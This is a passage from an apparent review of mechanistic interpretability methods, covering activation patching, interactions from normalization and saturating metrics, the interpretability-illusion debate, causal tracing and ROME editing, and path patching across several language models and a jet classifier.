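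The two mechanisms can operate at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied the small open model Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one after another. The backup response grew with the number of heads removed. The heads that normally suppress copying did so less, and by the tenth removal their suppression had almost disappeared. The measured effect of removing one retrieval head therefore depends on how many others are already missing. The selected backups hardly responded when the experiment cut only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so losing that input alone does not account for their response.

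### Normalization and saturating metrics

Two components can interact even if no later head or MLP reads from either, because the final rescaling divides the state by its overall magnitude. McGrath and colleagues point out that the logits are a linear function of the layer outputs only if this divisor stays fixed. Patching one component changes the divisor and so rescales the contributions of all the others.

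Suppose that two components each write 3 in the direction of the answer, while the rest of the model writes 4 in an unrelated direction. Leaving aside a constant factor, one component alone gives

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 0.6$$

and the two together give

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+4^2}} \approx 0.83$$

which is well short of 1.2. The interaction is about −0.37, although the two components are independent in every other way.

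In practice, the effect of normalization may often be small. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5 per cent of the later response in the cases they checked. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the backups stood out more clearly, so normalization did not cause their result. However, both studies changed neurons or heads. Replacing a whole attention output or residual state can alter the magnitude of the stream far more, so normalization probably matters more for these larger units than it did in either study.

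The choice of metric can also create interactions. If two components each add exactly 2 to a logit difference, their effects may no longer add up once that difference is converted into the probability of the right name over the wrong one.

| Starting logit difference | Gain from one component | Gain from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

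The components look like inputs to an AND gate in the first row and to an OR gate in the second, even though only the starting point has changed. The probability curve is flat at both ends, so a patch that starts or ends there has little effect.

A metric that counts how often a patch changes the model's answer is even more extreme. If patching each of ten heads moves the logit difference a tenth of the way to a different answer, each head scores 0 per cent alone, but all ten together may score 100 per cent. A positive interaction could therefore come from the metric's threshold rather than from a gate in the model.

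### A head patched together with the stream

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was prompted for the largest of two or three numbers. To compare two numbers, a head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where MLP neurons compare them. The comparison needs both numbers at that position, so the arrangement resembles an AND gate.

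An AND gate would explain why a single clean head had almost no effect in a corrupted stream, and why the experiment had to patch the layer 13 stream as well. With three numbers it restored the complete state. With two it restored only the direction that encodes the second number. The stream patch alone served as the baseline, so the score for a head is

$$E(\text{head},\text{stream}) - E(\text{stream}) = E(\text{head}) + I(\text{head},\text{stream})$$

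This score includes the head's entire interaction with the stream. That is reasonable for finding which head matters, because every head is scored the same way. But it also means the score can't be compared with that of a head patched alone. If someone then measured the stream with the head as the baseline, the stream's score would include the same interaction, so the two scores together would count it twice.

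The study's results for individual directions show the size of the interaction. When the prompts differed in the first number, patching the direction for that number in the head's output changed the answer as intended in 46 per cent of cases, while patching the direction for the second number in the stream never did. Patching both succeeded in 67.5 per cent of cases, an interaction of 21.5 percentage points beyond the sum of the separate effects. When the prompts differed in the second number, the corresponding figures were 0, 79 and 88.5 per cent, an interaction of 9.5 points. Since these are rates of changed answers, part of both interactions may come from the threshold.

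### When a part has more effect than the whole

So far the larger patch has usually had the larger effect, but the reverse can also happen, most simply through cancellation. If one head in a layer adds 4 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3, patching the whole layer gives an effect of 1, which is smaller in magnitude than the effect of either head. The heads don't need to interact for this to happen, since the layer's effect is the sum of theirs. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a name mover head in layer 10 alongside a head that lowers the logit of the correct name. Patching only whole layers can miss such a pair.

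*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found a much greater imbalance within one residual state. At the position of the first number, patching a single direction after layer 13 had the intended effect in 94 per cent of cases, while patching the complete state, which contains that direction, succeeded in 7.2 per cent. The intended effect was for the model to treat the first number as the larger one while still reading its actual value from the corrupted prompt. The complete state carries more information than this comparison needs, and the extra information seems to interfere. In one case, the clean number was 96 and the corrupted number was 20, and the model answered "26".

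A direction can also have a large effect through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They studied GPT-2 small on pairs of sentences that have the same right answer and differ only in which name comes first, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, influence the name movers by signalling the position of the repeated name. Replacing this signal with the one from the other sentence should make the model predict the wrong name.

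Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it at the last position, to the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and to the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP is an unlikely place for the signal, because earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. In the table, 100 per cent means that the average preference for the right name has disappeared, and a negative value means that it has grown.

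| Site patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Entire residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

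One of the layer's 3,072 directions had a substantial effect, while the whole layer had a slight effect of the opposite sign. If the effects roughly add up, the remaining directions must together contribute about −55 per cent.

### The dormant pathway, step by step

The "disconnected part" in the table exists because an MLP has more neurons than outputs. A matrix converts 3,072 activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the stream. Activations can therefore vary from one prompt to another along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer without affecting the output.

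Makelov and colleagues explain the consequence with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$ again:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. The third does all the work. Now patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ along the direction that combines the first two values equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

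1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the run that receives the patch. Their coordinates along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, the disconnected value.
2. The patch replaces this one coordinate, so it adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1). Half of the change has gone into $h_2$, which was 0 in both runs.
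4. The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had patched $h_3$.

If the patch replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely, the hidden values are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. So the direction has an effect of 4, while the plane that contains it has an effect of 0. The perpendicular direction in that plane, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has an effect of −4. Because this network is linear, the two effects add exactly, and they cancel as the effects of the opposing heads did.

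The trained direction in GPT-2 closely follows this pattern. Its disconnected and connected parts have similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, but the disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders much more sharply. The patch made the MLP's output vary strongly along the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, where it had previously varied only weakly and with the opposite sign. It did this by using a difference that the model discards to make the MLP produce an output it hardly ever produces on this task.

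The trained direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it (140.7 versus 123.6 per cent), but it keeps most of that effect when the part that the name movers cannot read is removed. A part having a larger effect than the whole is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because everything earlier components have contributed at a position has to pass through it.

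### The reply, and how far it succeeds

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect these directions to avoid the dimensions that the next matrix discards. So a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too.

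To show that the test can fail, Wu and colleagues apply it to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Part of $h_3$ is disconnected too, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With this part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ loses 80 per cent of its effect.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the definition of patching along a direction requires, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction then also gives an output of 5, so it passes the test too. A network with a single output has only one connected direction in its hidden layer, so removing the disconnected part and rescaling turns every candidate into the same vector. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test works in an MLP with 768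 outputs.

The general point about distributed representations still stands, and Makelov and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, much as opposing heads do, but they consider this unlikely for two reasons. First, their theory predicts such a direction in practically every MLP between two communicating components, and near-perfect cancellation in all of them would be surprising. Second, they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The second reason is more convincing because random weights contain no learned information about names. This result suggests that the effect depends on the MLP's position and the geometry of its hidden layer.

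Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference. The direction that lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several contributors, and that three components of this strength would reliably change the answer. Counting changed answers can miss components that move the logit difference only part of the way towards a different answer. In Wu and colleagues' results for layer 8, directions trained on single heads all scored 0 per cent, a direction across heads 6 and 10 scored under 20 per cent, and one in the whole attention output scored about 48 per cent. They conclude that the information is spread across the heads. That may be right, but the single heads would also score 0 per cent if each had only a partial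 effect on the logit difference.

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer. This weakens the factual example but not the one about names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

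The two groups disagree much less about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 70 per cent of answers, compared with 4 per cent for the best direction in the MLP's hidden layer and none for the best in the MLP's output. Neither group treats the 46.7 per cent figure as evidence that this MLP supplies the position of the names.

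## How has the choice of unit shaped published claims about where a behaviour is located?

The best-known localization claim about language models comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) concluded that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle using MLPs in its middle layers, as it processes the last token of the subject's name. Their evidence came from patches of very different sizes, and later studies have tested how much the conclusion depends on patch size.

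### Causal tracing and its windows

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses the probability of the right answer as its metric. They applied it to 1,000 facts that the model knew. They corrupted prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings and lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent.

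"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the clean value of a single residual stream state, at one layer and one token. Restoring single MLP or attention outputs generally had negligible effects. The paper therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, from four layers below a central layer to five above it, and moved this window through the model. The table gives the largest average gains. GPT-2 XL's residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide, and the gap to be closed was 18.6 percentage points.

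| Activations restored | Token | Numbers replaced | Gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state, at layer 15 | Last of the subject | 1,600 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, around layer 17 | Last of the subject | 16,000 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 16,000 | 8.0 |

The second and third rows share a unit, since each patch replaces the complete output of either the MLPs or the attention in ten layers at the same subject token. The MLPs' effect is about four times as large, which is good evidence that MLPs matter more than attention at that token. The two attention rows also share a unit, and they show that attention matters much more at the end of the prompt than at the subject. Its effect at the end of the prompt is larger than the MLPs' effect at the subject, so the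 table doesn't support a general claim that MLPs matter more than attention for recalling facts.

The first row uses a different unit from all the others. The residual state at layer 15 includes the outputs of layers 0 to 15 at that token, while the MLP window covers layers 13 to 22. The two patches share only the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15, so we can't conclude that MLPs supply 6.6 of the 8.7 points. It is also uncertain which patch has the larger effect. According to an appendix, restoring the best residual state raised the probability to 15.0 per cent on average, a gain of 6.5 points, which is close to the MLP window's 6.6.

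Windows also blur the layer-by-layer curve. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so if one MLP produced the whole effect, the curve would show a plateau ten layers wide. Meng and colleagues cut the windows off at the edges of the model. A window centred on the first layer contains six layers and one centred on the last contains five, which tends to lower both ends of the curve. The peaks at layers 17 and 32 are far enough from the edges to avoid this problem.

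A further experiment supports the role of MLPs without comparing different units. Meng and colleagues restored the same residual states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this change.

### From a window to a single layer

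Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, not that each fact sits in one particular layer. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second weight matrix of a single MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* notes that tracing restores ten layers without singling out any of them, while ROME changes only one.

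Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring the same layers separately. They patched each MLP output in GPT-2 XL on its own, at the last subject token, and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring those layers together had a larger effect. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sums. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak near layer 15.

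The difference comes from interaction between the layers. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers together may keep corrupted information from spreading within the window, and that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can perform alone. Using probability as the metric could also explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. They tried several combinations of window size, metric (including logit difference) and type of corruption, and the joint peak was typically at least 20 per cent higher.

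A rough calculation shows how much the unit matters. If the ratio of 1.59 also held for Meng and colleagues' prompts, their ten MLPs would have separate effects that sum to about 4.2 points, or 0.4 points each. The MLP figure would then be three quarters of the residual state's 8.7 points for a window of ten, but only about a twentieth for a single layer. (The two studies used different prompts, so the ratio may not carry over exactly.)

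Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. Meng and colleagues' choice is consistent with this advice. But a window's score measures the combined effect of its layers, so it does not show how much any one of them contributes.

Like the window, the use of noise sharpened the result. Zhang and Nanda also tried replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With this replacement and five-layer windows, the clear peak near layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in ordinary text.

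The apparent importance of the last subject token depends partly on the metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, the effects at this token, summed over all layers, were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

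The advantage of MLPs over attention at the subject also varies between models. Meng and colleagues noticed that attention in the first layers had a more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated causal tracing on a wider range of models and found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patches from gradients. It found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues in all the language models it tested, one in early layers at the subject and one in late layers at the end of the prompt, but both attention and MLPs were active at each.

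### Does the traced layer predict where editing works?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that might also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known by GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For each fact, they measured the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, at nine depths. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

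At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. It was close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to predict. They averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. The 94.7 per cent probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the others.

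Hase and colleagues' further experiments are less open to this objection. They tried four editing methods on five problems, including replacing, erasing and strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for the tracing effect to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the true answer even though noise had corrupted the subject.

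A mismatch between units could have caused the poor prediction, since tracing restored five layers and ROME edited one. Hase and colleagues checked this with two methods that spread an edit over the same five layers that tracing had restored. The prediction did not improve, and it was no better for facts where the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing identifies where the model's activations carry the information, while editing depends on where a change can override it. The paper suggests that this is because many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. An edit to one layer can then outweigh what the model has accumulated over five or ten others.

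Two later studies support this separation. Makelov and colleagues show that a rank-one edit is approximately equivalent to patching along a single direction. They expect such directions in practically every MLP between two communicating components, so they also expect edits there to succeed, whether or not the MLP recalls the fact. That fits ROME's high scores throughout GPT-J. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given location by adapting methods for aligning language models. They give an example in which such edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model.

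An edit that succeeds at a traced layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there, because it might have succeeded at other layers too. For the same reason, Hase and colleagues' result doesn't refute the tracing, and they accept that tracing can still show where MLP outputs contain factual information. Editing can't show whether one MLP or ten are responsible. The most direct evidence is still single-layer patching, which shows weak effects spread over several layers.

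### One MLP against one head

Many studies list MLPs and attention heads in a single ranking. Each layer has one MLP but several heads (12 in GPT-2 small and 25 in GPT-2 XL). Suppose each of 12 heads adds 0.5 to the logit difference and the MLP adds 4. The MLP then contributes eight times as much as any one head, but the heads together contribute 6, more than the MLP. A ranking of individual components would put the MLP first and might lead a researcher to ignore attention.

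This error does not always change the conclusion. In the elliptic-curve study, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, the ratio of 7.5 compares the MLP in the second layer with individual heads. The models have two layers of four heads each. Even if all four heads in the second layer always pushed in the same direction, their combined contribution would be at most 4/7.5, or 53 per cent, of the MLP's. For all eight heads in the model, the limit is 107 per cent, so the ratio alone does not rule out that together they match the MLP.

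The study also measures the heads as a group, and they account for less than 15 per cent of the variance in the logits, so the MLP still contributes more than all of them together. It also contributes more than three times as much as the first layer's MLP, so a comparison between units of the same kind identifies the same component.

The regrouping cannot correct for the restriction to direct contributions. The models make their prediction at an extra token placed before the data, which starts out the same for every curve. MLPs do not move information between positions, so any information about the curve that the second MLP uses at this token must come through the heads. If a researcher patched the outputs of all eight heads at that token, the two MLPs would recompute their clean outputs and the recovery would be exactly 1. The second MLP's large contribution therefore depends on the heads,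 even though they add little to the logits directly.

### What splitting an attention block would do

Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided the mismatch between heads and MLPs in one of their experiments on Qwen3-4B by patching each layer's complete attention output or complete MLP output. They used 71 pairs of prompts that offered a smaller sum of money soon or a larger one later, often with an explicit time horizon, and ranked the components by the average of their denoising and noising effects.

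The attention block in layer 24 had the largest effect under noising, about 0.56, followed by the attention block in layer 21 at about 0.31 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 at about 0.27 and 0.24. Each unit is the whole output of an attention block or MLP in one layer, so the comparison doesn't favour either type by dividing it more finely.

Qwen3-4B has 32 heads in each layer. If the layer 24 attention block's effect of 0.56 were the sum of equal effects from its heads, each head would score less than 0.02. A single head would need about half of the block's effect to match the MLP in layer 35. Splitting attention into heads while leaving the MLPs whole could therefore move the two late MLPs to the top of the ranking without any change to the model.

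Self-repair and interactions between heads could make the real scores higher or lower than this estimate, so 0.56 is not a firm limit on the effect of patching one head.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe "attention heads at layers 21 and 24" as the most important individual components. But they patched all 32 heads of a layer together, so their experiment can't show whether one head, a few or all of them produced the effect.

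They had also used gradients to estimate the effects of single heads and neurons. A few heads in layer 24 stood out, but even the highest-ranked components each accounted for well under 1 per cent of the total score. This suggests that the block's effect is spread over many heads, though the scores are estimates rather than patching results and come from a different set of prompts.

The choice of units in the gradient experiment favours attention instead. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has 32 heads but 9,728 MLP neurons, so the MLP's contribution is divided among far more units. Heads made up most of the highest-ranked components, and the share of neurons grew as Rios-Sialer and colleagues extended the list. That pattern would be likely even if attention and MLPs contributed equally overall. The totals for each type depend less on how finely each is divided, so they are a better guide, and attention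 also had the larger share of the total.

### How localization claims become inflated or deflated

The cases above involve six different errors. Some concern the size of the unit, while others concern what a researcher measures or infers.

| Source of the error | Effect on the claim | Case |
|---|---|---|
| One unit includes the work of earlier components | Inflates the larger unit | A single residual state beside a window of MLP outputs in causal tracing |
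| A researcher patches several units together and credits each with the result | Inflates each unit | Ten MLPs whose joint peak is 1.59 times the sum of their separate effects |
| A ranking divides one type of component more finely than another | Deflates the finely divided type | Single heads beside a whole MLP in the elliptic-curve models, and neurons beside heads in Qwen3-4B |
| A claim names a smaller part than the one patched | Inflates the smaller part | The effect of a 32-head attention block, credited to "heads" |
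| A ranking counts only direct contributions | Deflates components that act through later ones | The heads that supply the final MLP in the elliptic-curve models |
| A successful edit counts as proof of location | Inflates the edited layer | ROME edits that work at almost every depth of GPT-J |

Several of these errors can affect the same comparison. In causal tracing, inheritance raises the score of the residual state, and joint restoration raises the score of the MLP window. The ratio between the two scores could therefore be too high or too low, and correcting only one error could make it less accurate.

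## Which experiments separate what a component adds from what it passes on?

Researchers can separate a component's direct effect from the responses of later components by freezing some of those later components at their values from an unpatched run.

### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects the output through one chosen receiver. The receiver can be a later head or the final residual state, from which the model calculates its logits. Wang and colleagues introduced the method as a form of noising, with corrupted activations from sentences of the same type that contain three unrelated names. It works as follows:

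1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted activation, freeze every other head at its original activation, and let the MLPs and the normalization recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would have had without being frozen.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

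Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the recorded value contains only the change that travelled from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head.

When the receiver was the final residual state, corrupting the three name movers in GPT-2 small greatly lowered the logit difference, and corrupting two other late heads greatly raised it. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Wang and colleagues next made the name movers' queries the receiver and identified four S-Inhibition heads, each of which lowered the logit difference through those queries when corrupted.

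Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the same procedure on GPT-2 Medium for the task of naming the colour of one of three objects. Path patching to the queries of the heads that copy the colour identified a few earlier heads, which seemed to collect information about the question. Blocking these heads' attention to the object's name reduced accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9 per cent. The blocking experiment supports the route that path patching identified.

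In both studies, a "direct" effect can still pass through MLPs, because only the heads are frozen. In the earlier linear example, head A writes 2 towards the answer, and the MLP turns A's output into another 4. Path patching from A to the final state gives 6 if the MLP is recomputed and 2 if it is frozen. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different direct effects for the same head just because one froze the MLP and the other didn't.

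Researchers can also freeze only part of a head, such as its attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this separates changes in which positions the head attends to from changes in the information it takes from them. The separation is useful when comparing a learned direction with the whole state that contains it. Patching the direction can make a head attend more to the patched position even where patching the whole state would not, so the direction may have its effect through a route that the larger patch does not use.

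### Mediation and amplification

Suppose patching A and patching B both affect the output, and B comes after A. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible explanations. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B reads and strengthens A's signal. The table gives invented effects for a simple case of each.

| Experiment | Mediation | Amplification |
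|---|---|---|
| Patch A and let B recompute | 6 | 6 |
| Patch B | 6 | 2 |
| Path from A to the output, with B frozen | 0 | 4 |
| Path from A to the output through B | 6 | 2 |

Patching B is enough to separate the two cases in this two-component model, but it may not be in a larger one. If A worked only through B and a third component that supplied the other 4, patching A would still give 6 and patching B would still give 2. Only patching the direct path from A to the output, with all later components frozen, shows whether A contributes anything itself.

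Freezing later components also reveals effects that they would otherwise hide. In the earlier example of self-repair, a head contributed 10, but removing it had an effect of only 3 because a later component made up or cancelled the other 7. With that component frozen, removing the head has an effect of 10, whether the component is a dormant backup or a constant counterweight. The direct effect therefore cannot distinguish between the two.

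Paths also help explain the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where denoising a single neuron restored the answer but denoising the earlier head did not. The neuron's clean output already reflects everything earlier components did in the clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring both the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron has the same effect as denoising the neuron. In the noising direction, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean, so three paths are necessary. The neuron's high score therefore partly reflects information that the head passed to it.

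### Leaving the other components free

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used a variant they call total-effect path patching to study how five language models choose facts and rules while solving logic problems. For each pair of heads, they corrupted the sender in a clean run and let every other component recompute. They then copied the receiver's altered activation into a second clean run and measured how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs disappeared.

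This score includes every route from the sender to the receiver. Suppose that head A affects only head B, B affects only head C, and C writes 6 towards the answer:

| Sender and receiver | Other heads frozen | Other heads free |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6 | 6 |
| B to C | 6 | 6 |
| A to C | 0 | 6 |

When the other heads are free to change, A and C appear connected even though C never reads A's output. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise treating the links in their diagrams as causal dependencies, without assuming that the heads communicate directly.

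The receiver's own influence limits the score of a sender-receiver pair. Suppose that corrupting one receiver removes 0.30 of the gap and corrupting another removes 0.05. If the response is linear, a sender that moves the first receiver a third of the way to its corrupted value scores about 0.10, while a sender that completely determines the second receiver scores only 0.05. Ranking pairs by score therefore favours those with influential receivers, even if the connection is weaker.

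The same limit applies to Wang and colleagues' version when the receiver is a head, because step 4 measures the output after changing only that head. It does not apply when the receiver is the final residual state. A head's effect on the logits and its effect through another head are therefore scored on different scales, even if both scores are fractions of the same gap.

### Exchanging an output in the final stream

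A simpler way to measure a direct effect uses the fact that the final residual state is a sum. The researcher takes this state from the corrupted run, subtracts the component's corrupted output and adds its clean output:

$$x_{\text{final}}' = x_{\text{final}}^{\text{corrupted}} - c^{\text{corrupted}} + c^{\text{clean}}$$

The model then normalizes this state and converts it to logits. No later head or MLP can respond to the change, so this measurement also excludes routes through MLPs. In the linear example, it gives 2 for head A and 4 for the MLP, and the MLP's contribution no longer counts towards both.

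In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.2 1B. They told the model to act as different kinds of student, such as a "good student" or a "bad student", and gave it multiple-choice questions. For each of ten pairs of personas, they kept the questions the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second. They then patched activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the average logit of the four options.

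Poonia and Jain found that MLP layers 1 to 3 had consistently large effects across all ten pairs when later components could respond. When they exchanged the MLP outputs in the final stream alone, only MLPs near the end of the model had direct effects. A ranking of the MLPs would therefore emphasize the early layers if it used total effects and the late layers if it used direct effects.

The architecture guarantees part of this result. Patching the first MLP at the persona word alone had almost the same effect as patching it at every position. The model predicts the answer from the last position, so the MLP's output at the persona word can affect the answer only through attention, and its direct effect must be zero however important it is.

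Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs build a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses. Their finding that patching the early MLPs with activations from a persona such as "good" made some heads attend less to racial terms, which they had attended to strongly, supports the claim about attention. The evidence that the MLPs add meaning is weaker, because their input already identifies the persona word and later heads might only be reading that identity from the MLPs' output.

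### Negative scores in a jet classifier

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions, as coming from either a top quark or a lighter particle. The model's score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two classes. They corrupted inputs by replacing a jet's particles with those of another jet, then copied the clean output of one attention head at a time into the corrupted run.

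They call the resulting recovery a "direct effect", but their definition does not freeze the components after the head, so it is a total effect in the terms used here. *HydraHead* (2026) uses the same label for ordinary activation patching, so readers need to check which components a study held fixed.

The right-hand column below shows the approximate change in the model's score for each reported recovery. The average score was 0.021 in the clean run and 0.089 in the corrupted run, so the denominator of the recovery formula is −0.068.

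| Head | Role according to the study | Recovery | Approximate change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | Primary source | +4.25 | −0.29 |
| Layer 3, head 3 | Readout | +0.71 | −0.05 |
| Layer 1, head 0 | Relay | −1.13 | +0.08 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Secondary source | −1.92 | +0.13 |
| Layer 1, head 3 | Relay | −2.48 | +0.17 |
| Layer 1, head 1 | Relay | −2.95 | +0.20 |

Rai and Ganguly interpret the primary source as a head that can supply most of the useful signal alone. They argue that the heads with negative scores depend on this signal, so their clean outputs do not fit the rest of a corrupted run. As further evidence, they disabled all 16 heads and restored the six in the table one at a time. They measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Restoring head 3 in layer 1, after four others had been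 restored, raised AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, more than any of the previous three restorations.

This explanation is plausible, but the recovery scores are weak evidence for it. A recovery of +4.25 means that the head moved the score past its clean value by more than three times the original gap, which was very small. The clean average is near zero, which suggests that Rai and Ganguly averaged over both classes, since top-quark jets score about +3.7 and the others about −2.5 late in the model. A head that helps separate the classes raises one group's scores and lowers the other's, and these changes largely cancel in a combined average.

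In their ablations on top-quark jets alone, disabling the primary source lowered the average score by about 1.5, which is 22 times the gap used to calculate recovery. Disabling the relay head (layer 1's head 3) also lowered it by about 1.5, and disabling both lowered it by 2.57, so the relay head still contributed about 1.1 without the primary source. It seems to depend somewhat on the source, but much less than one might expect of a relay.

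A second corruption method, exchanging complete jets, gave all six heads the same signs as before. But when the corruption was added random noise, the gap between the runs changed sign, so the same change in the model's score would have counted as positive recovery under one method and negative recovery under the other. Reporting the unnormalized changes for each class would avoid this problem. Exchanging each head's output in the final stream would not work here, because the heads write to the particles' states and the model predicts from a separate token.

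Rai and Ganguly also measured connections between heads by how much the receiver's output changed. The primary source scored between 1.19 and 1.45, and the relay heads' connections to the readout head scored between 0.68 and 0.75. These scores cannot be compared with recoveries, because a large change in a head's output may have little effect on the prediction.

### What freezing does not solve

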